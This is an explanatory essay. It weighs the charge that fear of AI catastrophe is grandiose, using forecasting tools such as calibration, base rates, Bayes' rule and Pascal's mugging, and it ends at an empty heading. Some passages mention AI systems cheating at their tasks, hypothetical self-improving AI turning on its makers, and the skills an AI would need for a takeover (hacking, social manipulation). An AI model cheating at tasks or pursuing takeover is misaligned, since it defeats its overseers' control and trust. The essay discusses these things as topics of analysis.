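# Is fear of AI catastrophe grandiose? How to judge the charge, and whether grand claims mislead forecasters

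## The dispute, and the forecasting ideas needed to judge it

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by artificial intelligence. Some people who build AI, and some who write about it, think one is fairly likely. They reason that companies are training systems to do more and more of what people do, including improving AI, that such a system may develop aims that conflict with human ones, and that beyond some level of ability nobody could stop it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance against an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to. In reaching that figure, Alexander weighs arguments on both sides. Values like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and current systems already cheat at their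 tasks, but today's language models seem surprisingly friendly, and AI may help solve the problem before it turns deadly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Evan Hubinger, a research lead at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Other people hear such numbers and find the stance self-important, childish, or a substitute for religion. Their objection, the grandiosity charge, is that belief in AI catastrophe reflects inflated ideas of one's own importance, era or cause. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the charge in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), which has headings including "Grandiosity" and "Megalomania". He likened believers to nine-year-olds in a backyard tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying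 Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is "maximally important" and needs unprecedented investment. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), responds to one doomsday scenario with a comic song about nuclear war.

Both sides are responding to a civilisation-scale claim, meaning a claim that something will transform or destroy human civilisation as a whole. Arguments about such claims often confuse two questions: why people dismiss the claim, and whether holding grand views makes a person a worse forecaster. Suppose a patient ignores a diagnosis because the doctor is pompous. The pomposity explains the patient's reaction, but only hospital records could show whether pompous doctors misdiagnose more often than modest ones. Even if they do, this diagnosis may still be correct.

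In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger wennerberg (2026) discusses why people dismiss the predictions but declines to evaluate whether those predictions are true. Cegłowski's Idle Words talk disputes the arguments on their merits, then turns to what sincere belief does to a person. Cegłowski concludes that people who reach preposterous conclusions by long chains of abstract reasoning, and trust them, "are the wrong people to be running a culture". That may be true, but it is a claim about people's judgement, and supporting it requires a record of their forecasts, which Cegłowski does not offer.

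### Probability and calibration

A probability forecast is a number for how strongly someone expects an event to happen by a given date, such as a 70% chance that a parcel comes by Friday. Probabilities let readers compare very different events. Pinker points out that Alexander's published figures for extinction by AI, between one in five and one in three, make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. Pinker means this as ridicule, but it is also a fair use of the number, because readers can ask whether the two events really seem comparably likely.

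The event and the date matter as much as the percentage. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Alexander's 20% has no date and is about the goals of the first unstoppable AIs. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom wennerberg quotes, also says "maybe 20%", but for the chance that within a year AI stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. People can't settle whether 20% is too high until they say which of these they mean.

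Some critics reject these numbers as a guide for governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic (induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a subjective estimate) and that none of them supports the extinction figures in circulation. The complaint has some force, because a probability based only on a feeling looks the same as one based on a century of data. To tell them apart, readers need to know how the forecaster reached the number and how accurate such numbers have been in the past.

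Calibration is one way to judge a forecaster's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasts were informative, since it rained far more often after high numbers than after low ones, but the probabilities were too extreme. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but those forecasts won't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

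### Base rates and the outside view

A forecaster can get a first estimate from how similar cases turned out. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team that set out in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he, too, guessed about two years. The team finished the book eight years later.

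The guesses of two years came from the inside view, which is forecasting from the details of the case itself, here the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's answer supplied the outside view, which is forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Those similar cases are the reference class. An event's base rate is how often it happened among them, which for failure was 40%.

Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point, "the anchor for further adjustments". If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you would guess taller. Fox rated the textbook team a little below average, which made an already poor forecast slightly worse.

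The method doesn't specify which reference class to use, though. An aeroplane on the runway belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own make, and the class of planes its airline has flown in the past ten years, and each has a different crash rate. The cases in a narrower class are more like the one being judged, but there are fewer of them to count.

People also use "outside view" in a looser sense. In the Idle Words talk, Cegłowski imagines visitors in robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is on its way. Taking the inside view means engaging with their arguments. Taking the outside view, as Cegłowski uses the phrase, means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the speaking in unison, and concluding that this is a cult. That is a sensible enough way to respond to such visitors, but it doesn't use a base rate. Getting one would require counting how often the claims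 of such groups have come true, and applying it to people who worry about AI would require showing that they belong in the same class.

### Bayes' rule

Kahneman's example of the basketball player's mother leaves open how much taller to guess she is. When the guess is a probability, Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment from two inputs, a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion, and it often comes from a base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

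The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates both with J. Doe, an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million died that year, so the prior probability that Doe died is 0.87%. If we then learn that Doe was at least 75, the probability rises to 8.2%, because people of that age made up 57% of those who died and only 5.6% of those who lived, a likelihood ratio of about ten.

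The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and "posterior" means after the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 2% of boilers of a certain make break down each winter, so the odds that any one of them will are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. One begins to rattle, and rattling is five times as common in boilers that go on to break down as in those that don't. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5 in 54, or about 9%.

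Counting boilers gives the same answer. Of 1,000 boilers, 20 will break down and 980 will not. If half of those that will break down rattle, and a tenth of the others do, then 108 boilers rattle and 10 of them will break down, which is about 9%. An owner who hears the rattle and assumes the boiler will fail is therefore wrong, since it will most likely last the winter. But dismissing 9% as "unlikely" ignores a risk more than four times as large as it was before the rattle.

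The same rattle raises a prior of 0.1% only to 0.5%, but a prior of 20% to 56%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still end up far apart. In that case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their dispute under the rule comes from their priors. If sound boilers rattle as often as failing ones, the ratio is 1 and the rattle shouldn't change anyone's estimate. It is safe to multiply ratios only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Two plumbers' opinions are stronger evidence if each examined the boiler than if one examined it and told the other.

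### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance of rain on Saturday and Ben gives 30%. If it rains, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it stays dry, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09.

Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain"; halving it gives the scale used here. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster averaged about 0.10. A forecaster with no skill does better by giving the base rate than by claiming false certainty. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while giving rain a 0% chance every time would have scored 0.30, even though "no rain" was right seven times out of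 ten.

But one outcome proves little. If the real chance of rain on Saturday was 30%, Ben's forecast was exactly right, but Ana will still look like the better forecaster the three times in ten that it rains. Over a hundred such Saturdays the difference would be clear, because Ben's score would average 0.21 and Ana's 0.46. Kahneman is similarly cautious about the textbook, calling the accuracy of the outside view in that instance "surely a fluke" that should not count as evidence for the method.

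Forecasts of rare events take longer to judge. Say one engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing in the next ten years and another gives it 10%. The dam is still standing ten years later, an outcome the first engineer thought 99% likely and the second thought 90% likely. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore only 1.1, which is very weak evidence against the more worried engineer. About two dozen similar dams would all have to survive ten years to bring the ratio to about ten.

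Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because no score can ever count in their favour. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast, and if extinction doesn't happen, any probability above 0% worsens the forecaster's score. Someone who says 0% gets a perfect score in every future where anyone is left to keep score. Survivors will always find that no forecast of extinction has come true, whether the risk was high or low.

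This problem has partial solutions. Forecasts of a disaster that kills 10% of people can still be scored, because most people would survive to check them. So can forecasts of the smaller events that ought to come first if the forecaster's picture is right. For questions that resist objective scoring, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. That should discourage eccentric answers, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the forecasters share. Superforecasters have a tested record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, but that record doesn't cover extinction risk, so we can't simply defer to their estimates of it.

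### The order of judgement

A person who meets a civilisation-scale claim can take the steps in this order:

1. Pin down the claim: what happens, to how many people, by when. Do the same for the denial, since "that's absurd" is also a forecast, of something close to 0%.
2. Work out what the objection is aimed at. The speaker's vanity and the argument's third premise are different targets. Then ask whether a true claim of the same size would have provoked the same reaction.
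3. Treat the speaker's motives as evidence and ask for the likelihood ratio. If this person would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the statement moves nothing in either direction.
4. Choose a reference class before looking at the base rate it yields, try at least one rival class, and take a prior from them.
5. Move from the prior as far as the evidence about this particular case warrants, counting no piece of it twice.
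6. Look at the records. Compare how believers and scoffers have done on questions that have already come due, and adjust the weight given to each. Check too whether the fear has in fact drawn attention away from present harms, which bears on what to do about the claim and hardly at all on whether it is true.

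## What critics mean when they call the fear grandiose or sophomoric

Critics who call the fear of AI catastrophe grandiose may mean that it is false, that it flatters the people who hold it, that it sounds adolescent, or that it does harm. Each accusation needs different evidence, and not all of them bear on how likely a catastrophe is. Cegłowski's 2016 talk makes all four accusations, and people still share it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it in June 2026.

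### Cegłowski's case on the merits

Cegłowski's Idle Words talk opens in 1945, when physicists preparing the first atomic bomb test asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Colliding nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the physicists calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate, which means he doesn't object to civilisation-scale claims as such. He objects to the fear of AI because our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, whereas the physicists understood nuclear reactions fairly well.

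Cegłowski is criticizing *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he reduces its argument to six premises. Thinking minds exist. Brains are ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what they do. Many other kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps far cleverer than ours. Computers are still a long way from their physical limits. A mind running on a computer would think at electronic speed. Whatever its goals, it would try to improve itself. If all six are true, each version of the machine designs a better one, with no guarantee that its goals will resemble ours. Cegłowski's example is a robot built to tell jokes, which spends a weekend making itself funnier and tells its makers a joke on Monday that makes them die laughing.

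Cegłowski then gives eleven arguments against the fear. In several, he denies that intelligence brings power, pointing out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to the emus in the 1930s. In others, he denies that a clever machine would want to conquer anything, and gives the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. Most of the rest concern self-improvement. He argues that a surgeon can't find the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery and enhance it, and that children need years among other people before they show much intelligence. He also argues that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make another microchip, because most of what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation.

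Matthew Graves answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. Graves points out that a program doesn't need a body to influence people, because anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire staff. People are also easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail. He argues that one lost campaign against emus proves little about a long contest. Humans used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The roommate does show that a brilliant mind can lack ambition, but companies make money from systems that solve more problems faster, and nobody is paying for an idle one.

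The cat and the emus show that superior intelligence does not guarantee control, and Graves's replies show that it can be enough.

Neither side's examples yield a probability. Another of Cegłowski's eleven arguments counts against his own conclusion. He says people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming reliable morals into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. If he is right and such a machine is possible, disaster is more likely.

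### What later AI has overtaken

Of the critics' arguments, the one Cegłowski based on the AI of 2016 has aged worst. He said that successful systems were fairly simple neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and that they offered nothing to tweak "short of retraining on even more data". Some systems now do such tweaking. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its own language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems, which can make it better at making further changes. These examples also refute most of the brain surgery argument. Both come from a sceptic, the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

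Cegłowski's argument from childhood has held up little better. He expected an AI to learn at human pace, from human company. MIRI already had a counterexample in AlphaGo, which was about two years old when it played the 33-year-old Go champion Lee Sedol. Language models have since learned from text instead. That also weakens the desert island argument, since a system trained on a civilisation's writings is hardly cut off from human knowledge, and it need not work alone. Klainerman recounts that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

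The sixth premise, in its strong form, is still open, because nobody has shown self-improvement that sustains itself and accelerates without human help. Klainerman compares the problem to making life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another as a living cell. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that improved parts will add up to runaway self-improvement. It is weaker as a forecast, because the chemists have no working cell to start from, while AI companies already have a working process of improvement that they can automate piece by piece. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI that matches a laboratory's research staff some time in 2027, according to wennerberg, so part of this disagreement can be tested by the end of that year.

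Much of the fear would remain even if the idea of an intelligence explosion over a weekend were refuted. Most researchers who worry about extinction doubt that a single AI will suddenly surpass everyone, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many picture several competing systems that become more capable over years. That scenario depends on fewer of Cegłowski's six premises, though it also gives people more chances to notice trouble and stop it.

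His doubts about definitions and motives don't depend on the technology of 2016. "General intelligence" is still hard to define, and benchmark results don't settle what goals a much cleverer machine would have. Progress in AI doesn't affect his complaints about the believers either.

### The case against the believers

Cegłowski looks past the arguments to the people making them because he has learned that he is easy to persuade. In his twenties he used to drive home through the Vermont woods at night, listening to a radio show about fringe theories, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites an essay by Scott Alexander, who now gives a 20% chance of hostile AI. Alexander had found one crackpot history after another convincing, noticed that they contradicted each other, and concluded that his own conviction was a poor guide. Cegłowski's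 visitors in robes illustrate this worry. It is a good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty about unfamiliar subjects, but an easily persuaded listener should be equally wary of a funny, well-made talk against AI risk.

The "Grandiosity" section of the Idle Words talk quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines the happiness of future minds as teardrops of joy, enough to refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski objects that if that much is at stake, no other work is worth doing, whether on malaria, war or the poverty around Silicon Valley. He compares this to life under communism, where people had to do without basic comforts because fixing the world came first.

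Under "Megalomania", Cegłowski argues that people who expect a machine to take over the world have an excuse to take it over first. Under "AI Cosplay", he lists the skills that Bostrom thinks an AI would need for a takeover, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and says that believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the list themselves. His image of the frightened children in the tent makes a related point, that believers imagine a machine with their own ambitions and then fear it.

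The writer Venkatesh Rao made a similar diagnosis five years later in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (Rao, 2021). Rao is good at two-by-two diagrams, and he jokes about worrying that somebody will discover "the ultimate world-destroying 2x2". His serious argument is that clever people do well in the present civilisation, so they assume cleverness is what matters in general. They extend it without limit and arrive at a godlike version of themselves, which they then hope to become or fear to meet. If some other trait had brought success, Rao argues, other people would be on top and would be worrying about a different god.

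This may well explain who finds the fear attractive. To show that the fear is mistaken, Rao also needs to show that cleverness matters less than clever people think. Rao's evidence is that people with record IQs often lead unimpressive lives, but that compares humans with one another, while MIRI compares humans with mice. Whatever lets us build submarines and particle accelerators when mice can't has mattered a great deal.

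In the 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticises a broader set of beliefs that he calls the "ideology of technological salvation". Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, summarises it as the idea that once we align AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. The imagined future includes immortality, limitless energy and settlements across the galaxy. Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* reports Becker's argument that this future is implausible and morally fraught. He also argues that people would see their political choices more clearly if they accepted physical limits. But Farrell notes that Becker does not think the visions are inherently stupid.

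Most of that book's targets are hopes, and a reader could accept everything it says about immortality and space colonies without learning much about whether AI might kill people. Cegłowski groups the beliefs in the same way, under the heading "Transhuman Voodoo". The same people often do hold them, but MIRI replies that a person can worry about AI while thinking that galactic expansion is a waste and that molecular nanotechnology won't work. Becker addressed the fear more directly in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", an *Atlantic* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf calls the review scathing and deserved.

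### The comparison with religion

Cegłowski calls the belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, the imagined AI is all-powerful and all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil. Its believers feel great urgency and need money. He counts four routes to eternal life: medical nanotechnology, brain scanning, reconstruction of the dead from records, and a backup copy kept by whoever runs the simulation we may be living in. Farrell instead compares the belief to alchemy, and recalls how the Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) gives the precedent of Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who in 1014, after years of Viking raids, preached that the world was nearing its end.

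Some of the likeness to religion is real, but it fits the hopes about AI better than the fears. A wish for comfort could explain why someone believes a machine will raise the dead. It is a poor explanation for believing that everyone will be killed within ten years, although predicting doom does give the believer an important role.

The resemblance also doesn't show whether a belief is true. MIRI points out that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and you tell them apart by their arguments and results. One useful test is whether believers commit to dates and change their minds when the dates pass. The record is mixed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes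 revisions to its forecasts.

Critics can revise their views too, as the journalist John Horgan did. When he spoke as the token sceptic at a Singularity Summit in 2008, he treated the movement as a harmless cult for techies. In *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025), he still calls it a cult but no longer treats it as a joke, partly because ChatGPT came as a surprise and partly because the people involved have become so rich and powerful.

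### Which objections bear on the probability

A broken step in the argument or a run of failed predictions would be evidence that the belief is false, and so that the probability of catastrophe is low. Critics often add a different objection, that nobody can test the belief, as Cegłowski does when he calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". But if nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so this objection supports a wide range of probabilities rather than a figure near zero. It has lost some force since 2016, because researchers can now observe misbehaviour in working systems. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts who reject panic still want tighter oversight because of incidents already on record.

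A flattering motive is harder to establish than critics tend to assume. Good evidence would be a pattern of people taking up the belief when it raises their standing and dropping it when it hurts them. Rao's account is plausible but lacks that evidence, as does the charge in Jacobin that insiders use extinction to advertise their own importance. Even a proven motive would mainly affect how much weight to give a speaker's word. MIRI gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5. You can mock either of them for being a clown, so the mockery can't help you work out which sum is right. Critics can have flattering motives too. Cegłowski flatters his audience by inviting them to feel immune to an idea that "seems to bedevil smarter people".

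The complaint about style is the easiest to support. Farrell observes that Yudkowsky's magnum opus is a 660,000-word work of *Harry Potter* fan fiction. When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, wennerberg compared his tone to that of someone announcing that many colleagues are fans of *Magic: The Gathering*. Klainerman complains of a "cool doomsday scenario". The critics' own style is not always more mature. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Hamiel (2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* and likened the doom scenario to a phoenix rising from a sewer. Judging by tone would therefore count against both sides. Style is a reasonable filter for people who have no time to read the arguments, as MIRI accepts in its reply, but it adds almost nothing for those who have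 read them.

Some critics object to the fear's effects on where money, talent and political attention go. Cegłowski warns that people may die of cholera while everyone contemplates the infinite, and Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, likewise wants to get on with real problems. Such effects normally have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, but one alleged effect is an exception. Farrell writes that OpenAI's founders believed superhuman AI was near and that commercial interests could not be trusted with it, and that people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic to take the risk more seriously. If fear of AI helped create the companies now racing to build it, the fear may have made a catastrophe more likely. Critics who make this argument therefore have a reason to worry more, unless they also think the technology is harmless.

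### Pascal's mugging

Cegłowski says, "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." Multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability gives its expected value. A 1% chance of losing £1,000 has an expected cost of £10, so paying £5 to remove it is a good deal. This reasoning becomes a problem when the outcome is so large that the product is enormous however small the probability.

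Yudkowsky gave this problem its name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give him five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But some standard ways of setting a prior penalise a hypothesis only for the length of its description, and such a number takes only a few symbols to write. Under those priors, the probability falls far more slowly than the number of victims grows, so the expected number of deaths seems to justify paying the five dollars.

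Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with simpler numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do so is one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be an even trade, since its expected value is one day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 days. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

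Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but philosophers don't agree on what it is. Yudkowsky would rather question his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, and admits that he has no satisfactory solution. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own calculations. That seems sensible, because a person who says "one in 10 quadrillion" can't tell it from one in 10 quintillion, and whether to pay depends entirely on the difference.

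People who warn of AI catastrophe mostly don't argue from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work on AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a minuscule chance and then appealed to the size of the future. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, according to the magazine Arc. A larger sample gave lower figures that are still far from tiny. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates data from a survey of 1,321 AI researchers, whose median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

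Some often-quoted probabilities are for broader events. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI would turn out "catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both estimates appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

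Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair. With some eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future. People routinely insure against or try to prevent much smaller risks, including one-in-a-million ones, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out. Cegłowski's description therefore fits Bostrom's oceans of tears much better than it fits most of today's warnings, though none of this shows that 1% or 10% is correct, since anyone can state a number without good grounds for it.

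His charge still has some force against the narrower claim, which some people make, that the future could contain so many lives that even a minute reduction in extinction risk outweighs every other cause. A commenter on Brennan's post argues that the tiny probability in this claim is the chance that such a vast future ever arrives, and that a high risk of extinction makes it even smaller. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill us all soon should therefore rely less on the number of future lives to argue for reducing the risk.

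A high risk of AI catastrophe gives a person reason to work on it only if they have some chance of helping. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) describes a case in which God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everybody to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. Hell has a probability of 50%, but you should keep the wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

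That chance can be small without being absurd. Suppose 10,000 people could together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each person's share would be a one-in-a-million reduction, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation if eight billion are at stake. Governments have a better chance because they can pass laws that bind the companies, and whether those laws would work is an ordinary policy question.

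### Whether stakes should change a probability

As a rule, the stakes should not change the estimate of how likely an event is. Suppose a rattling boiler has a 9% chance of breaking down this winter, and a breakdown would cost its owner £3,000. A £100 service that would prevent the breakdown is worth buying, because it avoids an expected loss of £270. If the same boiler heats a hospital, where a breakdown would cost £300,000, the chance of a breakdown is still 9%, but the expected loss is £27,000 and it may be worth replacing the boiler today.

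The size of a predicted event sometimes affects its probability, because size is part of what is being claimed. Human extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least 10% of people, since extinction would include that. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal gives one chance in a thousand that the mugger will come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will come back with 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. In each case the reason is an ordinary one that we can state and check, and it doesn't depend on how much we would mind the outcome.

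The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more general rule, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". If one person's choice decides the fate of a billion others, then only about one person in a billion can be in that position, so each of us should start by assuming that we are very unlikely to be that person. Because the penalty grows as fast as the number of lives, the mugger gains nothing by claiming that more lives are at stake.

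This is the best version of the grandiosity charge, but it counts only against someone who believes that they personally will save the world. It doesn't count against the belief that AI may kill everyone, because everyone alive would be a victim, whatever their position. (The essayist Freddie deBoer's objection that we are unlikely to live in an exceptional era is a separate one.) Even against someone who expects to save the world, the penalty is only a starting point. Yudkowsky criticised it for ruling out roles that a person may have good evidence of holding. MIRI gives the example of the crop scientist Norman Borlaug. If he had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, almost any comparison with other people would have counted against him.

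People on both sides let the stakes affect their probability estimates. Some warners treat a catastrophe as likely because being wrong about it would be disastrous, while some critics treat it as unlikely because believing in it would require too much of them. At Los Alamos, the stakes were an excellent reason to check whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, but they had no effect on whether it would burn. Cegłowski comes close to the critics' mistake when he objects that the belief would make all other work seem irrational. If a 10% risk implied that nobody should treat malaria, that would be a reason to reject the rule that led from the risk to that conclusion. The 10% estimate would still have to be judged on its own evidence.

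## Why civilisation-scale claims are dismissed before they are examined

Some people reject the idea of AI catastrophe because they disagree with one of its premises, but many others dismiss it without examining the premises. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says most people are calm because they don't believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every way. The reviewer thinks AI companies' plan to build it is so ludicrous that people don't take it seriously enough to see the danger.

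The reviewer cites no survey for this, and the polls are mixed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. But people rarely raise the subject themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment when nobody prompted them. So some people laugh the claim off, while others agree with it when asked and then give it little thought.

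### Absurdity

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim unlikely because it sounds strange. It usually works. If a neighbour says his dog can read, for example, you can reject the claim without investigating it.

Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Yudkowsky on how dismissing claims that seem absurd can go wrong. People may trust appearances when they could have used the underlying laws. A helium balloon looks as though it should fall, but anyone who can calculate its buoyancy should expect it to rise. People may also let strangeness outweigh good data, or rely on today's sense of what is normal over a period long enough for it to change. In 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

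Rapid growth often causes this last mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues note that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth, including people who know about the bias. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about five-hundredfold in three years, so an accurate forecast of it will sound silly.

Yudkowsky also claims that, over the past few centuries, people who said "absurd" would have done better to say "I don't know". That is much harder to defend. His evidence is a set of strange things that happened, and a fair test would also count strange predictions that failed. Suppose that "absurd" means a probability of 1% and "I don't know" means 50%, and that we compare them by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 1% scores almost zero if the claim is false and 0.98 if it is true, so it does worse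 on average only if more than about a quarter of absurd-sounding claims come true. The real share seems to be far lower. Still, if even 5% come true, someone who always says 1% underestimates the probability of such claims by a factor of five.

Nobody can do without the heuristic, because every argument eventually relies on dismissing some possibility as too absurd to investigate. Alexander's example is Neom, a Saudi project that he had mocked as a skyscraper the length of Ireland. A critic might calculate that it would cost ten times its budget, but this assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. The critic could check their past projects, but would then be assuming that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology.

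Alexander thinks it is fine to dismiss a claim without further argument when everyone in the conversation agrees it is absurd. He objects when a writer claims to settle a live dispute but only laughs at one side. As a young man he looked for rebuttals of a book on extrasensory perception and found mostly jeering, which didn't help him work out what was wrong with the book's studies. AI catastrophe is a live dispute, since some of the people building AI take it seriously.

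### Distance

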